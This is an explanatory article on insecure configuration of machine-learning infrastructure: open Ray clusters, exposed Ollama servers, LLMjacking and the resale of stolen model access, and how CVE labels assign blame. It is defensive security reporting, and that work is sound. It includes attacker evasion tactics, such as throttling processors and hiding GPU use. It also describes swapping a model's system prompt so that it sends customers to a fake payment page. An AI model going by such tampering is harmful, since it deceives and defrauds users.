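# Insecure coding and configuration in machine-learning engineering: open model servers, mishandled training data and misconfigured infrastructure

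## How a machine-learning system is built and where outsiders can reach it

A machine-learning system is software that gets its behaviour from data. Engineers feed examples to a training program, which adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the examples. The weights are useless without ordinary software and services around them, including file storage, databases, web servers and cloud computing accounts. Intruders can break into these in the same ways they break into an online shop or a bank.

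Insecure coding and configuration in machine-learning engineering means mistakes in writing or setting up this surrounding software, such as a server that requires no password or a key left in a shared file. Attacks on the model's own behaviour are a different subject. An adversarial input is a picture or text that someone has altered so that the model misjudges it, and a prompt injection is an instruction hidden in text that a language model will read, such as an email. Both reach the model as normal input and can work even when the server is configured correctly.

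### A support chatbot from start to finish

An imaginary online furniture shop wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions. The chatbot will run on a large language model (LLM), a model that writes text. The shop has several years of chats between customers and staff, and one engineer to build the chatbot.

The shop's website writes every chat to cloud storage, a service that keeps files on a cloud company's machines. The files contain names, addresses, order numbers and sometimes a card number that a customer typed by mistake. The storage service is always reachable from the public internet, so only the permissions on the shop's folder keep strangers out. The website writes to the folder using an access key, a long string of characters that works like a username and password in one. Such a key is a secret, a credential that grants access to whoever holds it.

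Next the engineer cleans the chats in a notebook, a document that mixes code, notes and results. The engineer types code in a browser, and a notebook server runs it. Jupyter, a widely used notebook server, listens on port 8888; a port is a number that distinguishes the programs on one machine. To log in, the engineer copies a token that appears on the screen when the server starts. The token matters because, as the Jupyter developers point out, anyone with access to the server can run any code on it. The notebook machine now holds a second copy of the chats, along with the storage key the engineer used to fetch them.

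Training a language model from scratch would cost far too much, so the engineer fine-tunes one, which means taking a model that someone else has trained and published and training it a little further on the shop's chats. This needs graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once, and the shop rents several machines that have them. The engineer logs in with one key, fetches the chats with the storage key, and may need a token from the site that publishes the original model. During training, the machines exchange partial results over the network. PyTorch, a common programming library for machine learning, has a component for this exchange that sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere without checks. *Security*, the operators' guide for a model server called vLLM, explains that PyTorch's developers left out authorisation for speed and intend the component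 only for closed internal networks.

When training ends, the engineer saves the weights to a file and puts it in cloud storage beside the chats. Models can be large, and in an example from Ollama, the maker of another model server, one with 70 billion weights takes up 42 gigabytes of memory. No new program starts listening for network connections at this stage. But anyone who can overwrite the file can control how the chatbot behaves, and files in some formats, including Python's pickle, can run code when loaded.

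A model server is a program that loads a trained model and answers requests sent to it over a network. The furniture shop runs one called vLLM, usually found on port 8000. Each function of the server has its own network address, called an endpoint, and the shop's chatbot needs one or two of them. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 158 endpoints from the documentation of 15 programs for running models, including notebook servers. Only 23 generated text or chat. Another 28 loaded, listed, inspected or deleted models, 19 handled files, and 16 controlled notebook sessions and computing clusters.

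The shop also wants to send the hardest questions to an outside company's commercial model. It therefore puts a gateway between the website and the models. This program forwards requests to several AI models and holds their API keys, which are secrets that a program presents with each request. LiteLLM's *Quickstart* describes a set-up in which the gateway listens on port 4000 and keeps models, keys and spending records in a database. The outside company bills the shop for every request made with the shop's API key, whoever makes it, so the gateway gives the website a separate "virtual" key instead. The engineer can attach a budget and a list of permitted models to this virtual key. A master key gives full control of the gateway and, unless the engineer changes this, is also the password to its administration page.

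A customer's question now travels from the website to the gateway and then to the model server, and the answer comes back the same way. The website is the only program run by the shop that needs to accept connections from strangers.

### Who can connect

Whether strangers can connect to the others depends first on the bind address, the setting that decides whether a program accepts connections only from its own machine or also from other machines. The address 127.0.0.1, also called localhost, means the machine itself. If a program binds to it, the machine refuses requests from other devices before they reach the program. The address 0.0.0.0 means every network connection the machine has. Digital Citizen's *How to Expose Ollama to the Network on Windows* explains how to switch to this address at home so that other devices on the same network can use the model. On a rented cloud machine with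 a public address and no firewall (a filter that blocks unwanted connections), the same change leaves the program exposed, meaning that it can be reached from the public internet, whether or not anyone can exploit it.

Ollama and Jupyter both listen on 127.0.0.1 by default. The gateway in LiteLLM's *Gateway Quickstart* listens on 0.0.0.0, which makes sense for a program that a team shares but leaves restricting access to whoever installs it.

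The cautious default works well until the programs move to separate machines, because the shop's gateway cannot reach a model server that listens only on 127.0.0.1 of another computer. The quickest fix is to change the bind address to 0.0.0.0, but without a firewall this lets in everyone else too. A tunnel, which is a program that forwards traffic from a public web address to a program on localhost, can also open the server to outsiders without a change to this setting. Ollama's documentation includes instructions for two tunnels. Many companies run server software in containers, which are sealed packages that usually have their own private networks. The program inside such a container has to listen on 0.0.0.0 before anything outside can connect. The operator decides separately who may reach the container, and can easily get this wrong while thinking about the bind address.

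Hou and colleagues attribute much of the exposure they found to people assuming that a local service is safe and forgetting about container networking and port forwarding. That is plausible, but their evidence came from server scans, which cannot show what operators were thinking.

Setting one bind address correctly may not be enough either. vLLM's developers warn that PyTorch can open another port on all of a machine's network interfaces, even when the model runs on a single machine. They advise operators to block incoming connections to every port except the one meant for requests.

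### Who gets an answer

Authentication checks who is making a request, and authorisation checks what that user or program is allowed to do. Jupyter has authentication switched on by default and authorisation switched off, so anyone with a valid token can do everything. This hardly matters for one engineer with one notebook, since a person who can run code can do everything anyway. It matters a lot on the gateway, because the website has to be able to request answers but has no reason to create new keys or read the spending records.

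Some model servers restrict access less than their operators might expect. In vLLM, an API key protects only some of the endpoints. vLLM's developers list others on the same port that need no key, including one that generates text and one that pauses the server, so strangers can still use a server that has a key set. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* states that OpenVINO Model Server, a similar program, has no access restrictions or encryption on its endpoints. Both projects recommend a reverse proxy, a program that receives every outside request and passes only the permitted ones to the server.

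Encryption in transit protects data as it crosses a network. Web addresses that begin with "https" use it. When a server uses plain "http" instead, anyone who controls a network along the route can read the customers' chats and copy the API key out of a request. In April 2025 Hou and colleagues counted 320,102 AI-related services on the public internet and found that 129,811 of them, about 40 per cent, were accessible over plain HTTP. Encryption does not restrict who may connect, so strangers can still use an encrypted server that lacks authentication.

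### What an attacker can want

A furniture shop's rented graphics processors are worth money to anyone who can run programs on them, and so is its account with the commercial model provider. Security firms use "LLMjacking" to mean running language models on someone else's account or hardware. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports in Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) that victims have faced fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands, and that underground markets trade in the credentials. A bill can reach $100,000 within minutes, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. Some thieves set up proxy services that pass other people's requests through the victim's account.

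Credentials are often worth more than the machine that holds them. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM gateways, in which intruders stole credentials, set up persistent access and mined cryptocurrency. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that criminals built to automate such attacks. It takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

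In the furniture shop, an intruder who reaches the notebook server finds the storage key and can use it to read the customers' chats and copy the weights without paying to train a model. The notebook machine may also sit on the shop's internal network, where the order system and the accounts accept connections that they would refuse from the internet. It is hard to say how often thieves go after weights. Hou and colleagues list model theft among the risks, but they were looking for open servers and did not observe any thefts. Computing power and credentials, by contrast, appear as targets in all the attack reports above.

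### CVE numbers, severity scores and the list of exploited flaws

Defenders track vulnerabilities, which are software errors that let someone do what the design forbids, through a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Each entry has a number, such as CVE-2026-20253, made up of a year and at least four more digits. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE Records*, each record consists of a brief description and any relevant references. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) describes the programme as voluntary and international. The programme authorises other organisations to assign the numbers, including software vendors, open-source projects and research groups. The maker of a piece of software can therefore be the one who decides whether a complaint about it gets a number.

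The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) typically picks up a new record within an hour, and its staff then add a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In the current versions of CVSS, NVD counts scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high and from 9.0 upwards as critical. The base score depends on properties of the flaw itself, such as whether an attacker can use it over a network and without logging in. FIRST, the association of security teams that owns CVSS, stresses in its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) that the base score measures severity, not risk, and warns against using it alone. A critical flaw in the shop's model server has the same base score whether the server faces the internet or only the gateway can connect to it, but the flaw is an urgent problem in the first case and a smaller one in the second.

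Many vulnerabilities with high scores are never exploited, so the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a catalogue of those that have been since 2021 (SecurityWeek, *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*). According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, each entry must have a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy such as a vendor update. An attack on a honeypot, a decoy server that records what attackers do, counts as evidence, but scanning and researchers' demonstrations do not.

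In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 to federal civilian agencies. Agencies now rank their repairs by whether the machine is exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. The shortest deadline is three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*. Eight days after announcing the directive, CISA (2026) added to the catalogue CVE-2026-20253, a flaw in the data-analysis program Splunk Enterprise that left an important function without authentication. The directive doesn't bind private companies like the furniture shop, but CISA encourages them to follow the same approach.

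A server can be open to intruders and appear in none of these records. Jupyter allows an engineer to turn off authentication by leaving both the token and the password empty, though its developers advise against it. If the shop's engineer does this on an exposed notebook server, the fault is a misconfiguration rather than an error in the code, so it has no CVE number or score and cannot enter CISA's catalogue, however many intruders exploit it. An insecure default, a setting shipped by the maker that leaves users unprotected unless they change it, is harder to classify, because the maker may defend it as a design decision while users regard it as a vulnerability.

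## Flaw, insecure default or user error: the dispute over Ray

When a stranger mines cryptocurrency on the furniture shop's graphics processors, the cause may be an error in the software, a default setting, or a setting the engineer chose. The terms below distinguish these causes from each other and from their effects.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | An error in software that lets someone do what its design forbids | A model server asks for a key but accepts an empty one |
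| Insecure default | A setting the maker ships that leaves users unprotected unless they change it | A notebook server starts without a password |
| Misconfiguration | A setting the operator chooses that removes or fails to add protection | An engineer turns off the firewall so that two machines can connect |
| Exposure | The public internet can reach the server, whether or not anyone can exploit it | A fully updated server shows its login page to everyone |
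| Compromise | Someone without permission has gained access or control | A stranger's mining program is running on the server |

One server can fit several rows. Suppose the shop installs a program that ships without a password, opens it to the internet, and finds a mining program on the machine a week later. The server has an insecure default and a misconfiguration, and it is exposed and compromised, even though the software may contain no error. An investigator can usually establish exposure and compromise by testing the connection and reading the logs. The cause is harder to label, because each label implies that somebody is responsible.

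The CVE Program defines a vulnerability more broadly than the table does. It includes any conditions that allow someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". A maker and its users can disagree about what the implicit policy is, as happened with Ray.

### What Ray does with a job

Ray is an open-source framework for running Python programs across a cluster of machines. AI teams use it to train and run models too big for one machine. The company Anyscale maintains it.

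An engineer uses Ray by sending a job to the dashboard, a web service on the cluster's main machine. Ray runs the job's command, distributes parts of the work to the other machines and saves the output for the engineer. It does not limit what the command can do, because its purpose is to run other people's code.

In 2023 Ray did not, by default, check who was submitting a job. The security firm Bishop Fox (2023) showed that anyone who could connect to the dashboard of versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 could run commands on every machine in the cluster. In a typical installation on Amazon's cloud, those machines had full permissions over the account's virtual machines and file storage, so an intruder could move from the cluster to much of the rest of the account.

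Bishop Fox told Anyscale about Ray's missing authentication in August 2023. Around the same time, the researcher Bryce Bearchell sent two reports to Huntr, a flaw-reporting platform run by the security company Protect AI. Both were closed because Anyscale regarded the behaviour as intended. In November, five Ray flaws appeared in the CVE catalogue. Anyscale fixed four and disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which covers the missing authentication and has a severity score of 9.8.

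A disputed vulnerability is a CVE entry whose validity the software's maker or someone else contests. The entry stays in the catalogue with a "disputed" tag and an explanation, and the CVE Program does not decide who is right. According to the explanation in NVD's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), Anyscale considers the report irrelevant because Ray is not intended for use outside a strictly controlled network. Disputed entries are rare, and in January 2026 runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026) counted 120 among roughly 40,000 records for 2025.

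### Anyscale's argument

Anyscale gave its reasons in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It argued that Ray is designed to run whatever code users send, so anyone who can send the dashboard a request can already run code, and a flaw in the dashboard gives them no additional power. Anyscale also applied this reasoning to the four flaws it fixed, which it called bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

Anyscale therefore believes that operators must protect the cluster from outside, by keeping untrusted machines, including the whole public internet, from connecting to it. The company had considered adding a login but decided against it because users might trust it too much and neglect the network, creating a "facade of security".

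The argument is right that a login cannot make Ray safe for untrusted users, because a password does not limit what code does once a user is allowed to run it. Its weak step is assuming that anyone who can reach the dashboard is allowed to use it. This is true if the network admits only trusted people, but not on an exposed cluster.

Anyscale gave no evidence for its warning about false confidence, which is a prediction about how users behave. Its own hosted version of Ray had authentication enabled, according to its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*. This was consistent with its position, because a hosted service has to tell its customers apart, but it also shows that authentication is compatible with the way Ray works. Anyscale accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a future release.

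### The argument from foreseeable use

The critics first question whether users can be expected to isolate a cluster themselves. Doing so takes some knowledge of networks and often administrator rights, which an engineer who mainly trains models may not have. In *Security best practice for ray tune with on-premise cluster*, a thread on Ray's own forum, a user with a few machines had worked out that any computer could run code on them. Firewall rules might have helped, but the user would have had to go through the system manager to set them up. In *Securing the Ray clusters*, another forum user asked about built-in security and was told that there were probably no current plans for it. In an early version of their security documentation, Ray's developers conceded that running Ray on a secured network "is not always feasible" and offered some basic protections for that reason.

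The critics also argue that the usual ways of installing Ray made exposure more likely. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* describes published cloud installation templates that make the dashboard listen on every network interface. The industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the job interface. Oligo gives no figures for either point, and it sells software that detects this kind of attack. Still, many clusters were exposed to the internet, so the instructions to isolate them were not enough.

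The critics conclude that a maker who can foresee this should not ship a service that runs code for anyone who connects, whatever the manual advises. Version 4.1.0 of the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules* gave them some support. It recommended treating insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, but not well-documented changes that an authorised user makes to the settings. Exposed Ray clusters usually involved both, since the maker left out authentication and an operator or template opened the network.

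Another objection is that the disputed tag can hide the vulnerability from users. Many companies find vulnerabilities with a scanner, a program that compares their installed software with lists of known flaws. According to Oligo, many scanners ignore disputed entries, and Google's Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV) database did not contain this one in March 2024. Oligo called it a "shadow vulnerability" for this reason.

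That complaint is weaker now. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) now shows the entry with its score and a note of the dispute, and GitLab's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) is part of a database for dependency scanning. But a dependency scanner can only detect that Ray is installed, not whether strangers can reach the dashboard, and for two years there was no fixed version for it to recommend.

### ShadowRay and ShadowRay 2.0

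In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers were using the open job interface to take over clusters, and named the campaign ShadowRay. Most of the clusters it identified already had mining programs or reverse shells. A reverse shell is a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker type commands.

Oligo dates the start of the campaign to September 2023, but its evidence is thin. The first miner it noticed was installed on 21 February 2024. Internet scanning records showed that an address involved had been accepting connections on the relevant port since 5 September 2023, but this does not prove that an attack had begun by then. The scale is also uncertain. Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers, while Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 affected hosts in the same month.

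Oligo found database passwords, private keys for logging in to other machines, and tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe on the compromised machines. It also found tokens for Hugging Face, a site for publishing models, that would have let an attacker replace a company's models with altered ones. The job history showed that the attackers had repeatedly copied files of scrambled passwords. For most of the other credentials, Oligo's evidence shows that attackers could have taken them, but not that they used them. Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power were worth almost a billion dollars, based on rental prices rather than victims' losses.

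Anyscale responded with a tool that tests whether outsiders can connect to a cluster's ports. The tool can miss an open port if a firewall redirects traffic, so a clean result doesn't guarantee that the cluster is closed to outsiders. Anyscale described the victims' clusters as "misconfigured" and did not change the job interface.

In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) described a second campaign by different attackers, which Oligo discovered in early November 2025. They think it could have been active since September 2024. The attackers first sent small test jobs to addresses across the internet. Any cluster that ran one contacted a monitoring service, revealing that it was open. The attackers then submitted a larger job and used Ray's scheduler, which distributes work, to run their program on every machine in the cluster. Infected clusters spread the attack to other exposed clusters.

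The infected machines checked for new instructions every 15 minutes, at first on the code-hosting site GitLab. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, and by 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub. Their programs used only about 60 per cent of a machine's processors to avoid notice, hid their use of the graphics chips from Ray's dashboard, and shut down rival miners. The attackers mainly took computing power, but they also searched for Amazon credentials and installed tools for copying data out. Comments in the code suggest that a language model wrote some of it.

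By then Oligo counted more than 200,000 exposed Ray servers, some of them honeypots. Its researchers Lumelsky and Elbaz call CVE-2023-48022 a vulnerability throughout, but also write that the attackers did not need to exploit a vulnerability because they used Ray's features as designed.

### Authentication in Ray since 2025

Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, introduced token authentication almost exactly two years after Anyscale had promised a feature of this kind. All machines and users of a cluster share one secret token, and Ray rejects requests that lack it. Saglam (2025), writing for Anyscale in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, said that this filled a "missing layer" in Ray's security and called the feature "opt-out", meaning on unless the user turns it off. In fact it was off by default, and Ray's *Token Authentication* still listed the default as "disabled"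 in May 2026.

That default led to a second catalogue entry, CVE-2025-34351, which VulnCheck, a security company that can assign CVE numbers, registered on the day of the release. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray Token Authentication Disabled By Default Insecure Configuration* classified the problem as an insecure default and scored it 9.3. Six days later VulnCheck withdrew the number at the request of MITRE, which acts as the CVE Program's secretariat. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the number was withdrawn because this was not a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model" and because the number conflicted with the older entry.

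Avoiding a duplicate was a sound reason to withdraw it. The other reason is harder to reconcile with the rules of the time, which recommended counting insecure defaults as vulnerabilities and made no exception for a maker's security model. The CVE Program changed the wording in August 2026. Its rules still recommend counting defaults that allow direct exploitation, but organisations that assign numbers may now leave out defaults that are "consistently well-documented and widely-known". Ray's lack of authentication was certainly documented, but it is doubtful that it was widely known, given what Oligo heard from its experts.

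A related flaw had shown that network isolation was not always enough. CVE-2025-62593 affected Ray on developers' own machines, where the dashboard may accept only local connections. A malicious web page could trick Firefox or Safari into passing its requests to Ray, which would then run the attacker's commands. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw and that a token would also have stopped the attack, since the web page could not read or guess it. He calls isolation and authentication "complementary controls", a very different description from the "facade of security" of 2023.

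Ray has since changed the default in two steps, according to its documentation of November 2026. Version 2.59 turns authentication on for clusters that run on one machine. A script that starts such a cluster gets a token automatically, but if an engineer starts the main machine from the command line without a token, Ray only issues a warning and leaves the cluster open. Version 2.61 extends the default to all clusters. According to that version's documentation, the same command fails until the engineer creates a token or deliberately disables authentication.

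Operators who stay on an older version do not get the new default. The token never expires, crosses the network in readable form unless the operator adds encryption, and gives everyone who holds it the same access. Ray's security documentation therefore still requires operators to isolate their clusters and presents the token as extra protection.

### What depends on the label

Whether a problem is labeled a vulnerability or a misconfiguration determines who has to fix it. A program's maker can fix a vulnerability once and send the fix to everyone, but each operator has to find and correct a misconfiguration alone. Ray's operators had to do this for two years. Some cloud and platform companies took over part of the work, but operators who ran Ray on their own machines got no such help. Google Cloud published advice on securing Ray, and Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* describes a platform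 that automatically applies network isolation and authentication to every Ray cluster.

Nobody disputed that the browser flaw was a vulnerability, and it was handled differently. It had a fixed version from the start, and when CISA listed it as exploited in August 2026, federal agencies had three days to act. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026), also undisputed, covers a gap that let web pages delete jobs without authentication, which version 2.54.0 closed. Deleting a job without a login was therefore treated as a vulnerability even though people still disputed whether running one was. Anyscale's position can explain the difference, because Ray was supposed to block requests from web pages and failed to, but an operator could hardly work that out from the two entries.

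Whether users are warned also depends on the label. The CVE Program requires its members to display the disputed tag and the explanation, but this does not help a company whose scanner drops the entry. runZero recommends reading disputed entries individually, since there are so few. That is reasonable for a company with a security team, but not for the furniture shop's one engineer. The CVE Board (2025), which oversees the programme, discussed whether a panel should make final rulings on permanently disputed records, but some participants preferred to keep showing both positions and let users decide.

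Makers object to the label mostly because of the blame it assigns. Calling a problem a misconfiguration blames the operator, while calling it a vulnerability blames the maker, who may have good reason to object. JFrog's *Vulnerability or Not a Vulnerability?* (2026) describes an open-source maintainer who archived a project after someone registered a critical CVE that the maintainer thought dubious. Many such maintainers are unpaid, and each critical rating brings demands for a fix. Anyscale had a security team and a commercial product that already used authentication, so it could provide a safer default far more easily than a volunteer could. It was also better placed to prevent the attacks than thousands of separate operators, even though many of those operators had ignored its instructions.

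## Model servers that answer anyone

Like older versions of Ray, the model server Ollama does not require a password or key, so anyone who can connect to it can use nearly all of its features. Almost half of the AI services that Hou and colleagues found on the public internet in April 2025 were Ollama servers.

### Whether Ollama is public by default

Researchers disagree about whether Ollama servers are open by default. Hou and colleagues write that Ollama exposes its functions "publicly by default". Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a security company's advisory on a flaw in Ollama, also says the program listens on all network interfaces. But SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study of exposed Ollama servers, says the program accepts connections only from the machine it runs on until someone changes one setting.

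For an ordinary installation, SentinelLABS is right, as Ollama's documentation confirms. The setting that changes the bind address is called OLLAMA_HOST.

In Ollama's official container image, by contrast, the server listens on 0.0.0.0, according to *Probllama*, a 2024 report by the security company Wiz. Other machines still can't reach it unless the operator publishes the container's port, which means linking it to a port on the host machine. The start command in Ollama's container instructions publishes the port without specifying a host address, so Docker, the container software, uses all of the host's addresses.

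Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* warns that publishing ports is "insecure by default" for this reason. Docker also adds its own firewall rule to let the traffic through, so the operator's existing firewall may not block it. Baeldung, a programming tutorial site, set a machine's firewall to deny all incoming traffic and then started a web server in a container. The server still answered a request from another machine.

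Hou and colleagues' claim is therefore wrong for the program itself. It is roughly right for the container, which strangers on the internet can reach only if the host has a public address or another device forwards traffic to it. A scan can't easily distinguish the two kinds of installation, so it is unclear how many exposed servers began as containers. The kind of installation also affects who is responsible. An engineer who changes OLLAMA_HOST has at least chosen a new bind address, so the exposure is a misconfiguration. One who copies the official container command may never have seen an address, so that exposure is closer to an insecure default, for which Ollama and Docker share responsibility.

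### Firewalls, routers and proxies

A cloud company's firewall can still protect a server that listens on every address, unless an engineer who wants to let in one colleague writes a rule that admits everyone. Some set-up guides recommend similarly broad rules. *How to set up a provider*, written for users of the website software Drupal, tells readers to open Ollama's port to connections from any address in the machine's own firewall, and then start Ollama on 0.0.0.0. This is convenient on a closed office network, but on a machine with a public address and no other firewall, it exposes the server to the whole internet.

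A home router normally blocks connections that start outside the network. Port forwarding is a setting that sends such connections to a chosen device, and someone may turn it on to use a model on their home computer while travelling. SentinelLABS classified 56 per cent of the exposed Ollama machines as belonging to fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. A different grouping of the same data put telecom and residential networks at 32 per cent. On either count, homes probably account for a substantial share of the exposed machines.

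A reverse proxy can expose a model server such as Ollama even when the server listens only on 127.0.0.1, because the proxy runs on the same machine and passes outside requests to it. An engineer who checks only the bind address would wrongly conclude that the server is private. Ollama's example configuration for Nginx, a popular proxy, forwards every request that arrives at a public web address and includes neither a login nor encryption. Its examples for two tunnels don't include a login either. Operators have to remember to add one themselves, because the examples work without it.

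### What a stranger can do with an open server

Hou and colleagues sent requests without credentials to a sample of 384 Ollama servers and recorded which functions responded.

| Function | Share that responded | What a stranger could gain |
|---|---|---|
| List the installed models | 75% | Knowledge of what the server is for |
| Download a model to the server | 67% | A full disk, or a model of the stranger's choice on it |
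| Generate text | 57% | Free use of the owner's hardware |
| Upload a model from the server | 54% | A copy of the weights |
| Delete a model | 28% | An outage |
| Create a model | 9% | A model that follows the stranger's instructions |

Hou and colleagues suggest that operators had partly locked down functions such as deletion. This is doubtful, because Ollama has no built-in login that could protect some functions and leave others open. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, an April 2026 post in the newsletter insecurestack, reports a test on a private server in which Ollama deleted a model without asking for credentials. Also, only 2 per cent of the servers responded to a request for Ollama's version number, and few operators would hide that while letting strangers copy their models. Many requests probably failed for other reasons, such as the server not having the model they named. A response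 also doesn't prove that the server carried out the request.

Strangers who generate text on an open server use the owner's electricity or rented computing time. They can also shut out the owner's own users, because Ollama queues 512 requests by default and rejects any more until there is room. If the owner has signed in to Ollama's cloud service, which runs larger models on the company's machines, strangers can presumably use that account too. The local interface requires no authentication, and according to Ollama's documentation, a signed-in server authenticates cloud requests sent through that interface on the owner's behalf.

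In a 2025 study of 1,139 open servers, Cisco found that the list of models could reveal who was running a server, because the names of some customised models identified the operator. Copying weights matters only for customised models, since anyone can legally download a public one. Wiz found private models on exposed servers in 2024, and LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) warns that strangers can copy fine-tuned models out through Ollama's ordinary upload function. If the furniture shop ran its chatbot on an open Ollama server, a competitor could copy its fine-tuned model.

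The shop would quickly notice a deleted model but might not notice an altered one. An Ollama model can include a system prompt, a set of instructions that it receives before every conversation. A stranger could replace the shop's model with one of the same name that has a system prompt that makes it send customers to a fake payment page, and the website would keep using it. Cisco warns that servers with no running model, about 80 per cent of those in its study, are also open to unauthorised uploads and configuration changes.

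SentinelLABS considers tools the most serious risk. Tool-calling lets a model request an action, such as a database search, and use the result in its answer. Over 48 per cent of the machines in the study advertised this ability. An Ollama model outputs the name of a tool and its inputs, and the program that sent the request controls whether the tool runs. The figure therefore doesn't show that the machines can run code and use outside systems, as SentinelLABS says they can. A stranger who connects directly to Ollama would have to supply the tools. The owner's tools are at risk if strangers can also reach the program that runs them, such as a chatbot with access to the company's files.

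An exposed MCP server puts its operator's data and systems more directly at risk. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to tools, and an MCP server offers those tools over a network. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, a report for Pillar Security, Cohen and Fogel (2026) warn that an exposed server may let a caller read files, query databases or run commands. By late January 2026, probes for MCP servers made up 60 per cent of the attack traffic they recorded.

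### LLMjacking and the resale of access

The security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" for running language models at someone else's expense. In April 2024 it saw an intruder use a script to search a victim's systems for language-model credentials. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* describes stolen cloud credentials as the usual means of access. Cohen and Fogel also apply the term to attacks on servers that require no credentials.

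GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, set up honeypots that looked like Ollama servers. Its *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses produced 80,469 of those sessions within eleven days, beginning on 28 December, so the total makes the attackers seem more numerous than they were.

These two addresses probed more than 73 model endpoints, using OpenAI's and Google's request formats. The prompts were trivial, most often just "hi", probably because the sender only wanted to know which model would reply. GreyNoise concludes that the sender was looking for misconfigured proxies that would pass requests on to commercial models at the owner's expense. It attributes the probing to a professional criminal, mainly because both addresses had long been used in attempts to exploit other software. But the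 sessions were reconnaissance, and honeypots can't show how many real servers the sender found or used.

GreyNoise also describes a campaign that tried to make servers connect to outside addresses, partly through Ollama's function for downloading models. It came from 62 IP addresses in 27 countries, and almost all the requests shared one technical fingerprint. GreyNoise thinks security researchers or bug bounty hunters were probably behind it, because the requests used a standard testing service to confirm success. So some of the 91,403 "attacks" may have been well meant.

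Cohen and Fogel used honeypots, which recorded 35,000 sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, to trace what may happen after a server is found. They describe three stages, which they call a criminal supply chain. First, automated scanners look for open model servers and MCP servers. Other machines then test the servers, try placeholder API keys and check the quality of the answers, on average two to eight hours after public scanning activity. Finally, a website called silver.inc sells access to more than 30 model providers at 40 to 60 per cent below the normal price. The site advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency.

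The greeting on the shop's administration page used the alias "Hecker", which is fairly direct evidence of who ran it. The evidence connecting the probes to the sales is more circumstantial and depends partly on timing and network addresses. The shop's offerings also suggest that it mainly sold access to commercial models, and a buyer who wants one of those has little use for a small public model on a home computer.

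GreyNoise and Pillar may have been watching some of the same people. One of GreyNoise's two busy addresses is in the range of 256 addresses that Cohen and Fogel advise defenders to block because of silver.inc. This isn't proof, since different customers of a hosting company can share such a range, but it is a good reason not to add the two session counts together or treat them as independent evidence of how common the attacks are.

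### How a missing login magnifies a bug

In May 2026 Cyera published details of CVE-2026-7482, a flaw in Ollama with a severity score of 9.1. It is an out-of-bounds read, in which a program reads past the end of the memory that holds a piece of data. A model file includes a figure for how much data it contains, but Ollama did not check this figure against the file's actual length when converting an uploaded model to a more compact format. If the figure was too high, the server could copy unrelated contents of its memory into the new model, and the caller could then retrieve them.

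According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), a catalogue record, the leaked memory could include API keys, system prompts and the conversations of other people using the server at the time. Version 0.17.1 fixed the error. OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) gives a slightly lower score of 8.8 under version 4 of CVSS, which makes the flaw "high" rather than "critical" severity.

Errors of this kind are common in software that handles complicated files, but the lack of a login made this one much more dangerous. Only someone who manages the server needs to upload and convert models, and with authentication an attacker would have had to obtain that person's credentials first. In Ollama, anyone who could connect could use the function, and the server's memory held other people's secrets. A company that shared one server among its employees was at risk even if the server wasn't exposed to the internet,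 because any intruder on the internal network could read what the staff had been asking. Cyera advises operators whose servers were exposed to replace their keys as well as update the program, since an update doesn't secure keys that have already leaked.

Fixes also reach exposed servers slowly. In May 2024 Wiz reported CVE-2024-37032, a flaw that let outsiders write files anywhere on an Ollama server and so run their own code on it. Ollama's developers wrote a fix in about four hours and released it three days later, in version 0.1.34. In February 2026, 21 months after the release, LeakIX found that roughly 1,000 of 12,269 exposed servers still ran a vulnerable version. One reason may be that Ollama downloads updates automatically on macOS and Windows, while operators on Linux must rerun the installation script. In the official container the server runs as root, the account with full administrative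 rights, so an attacker who exploits the flaw controls the whole container.

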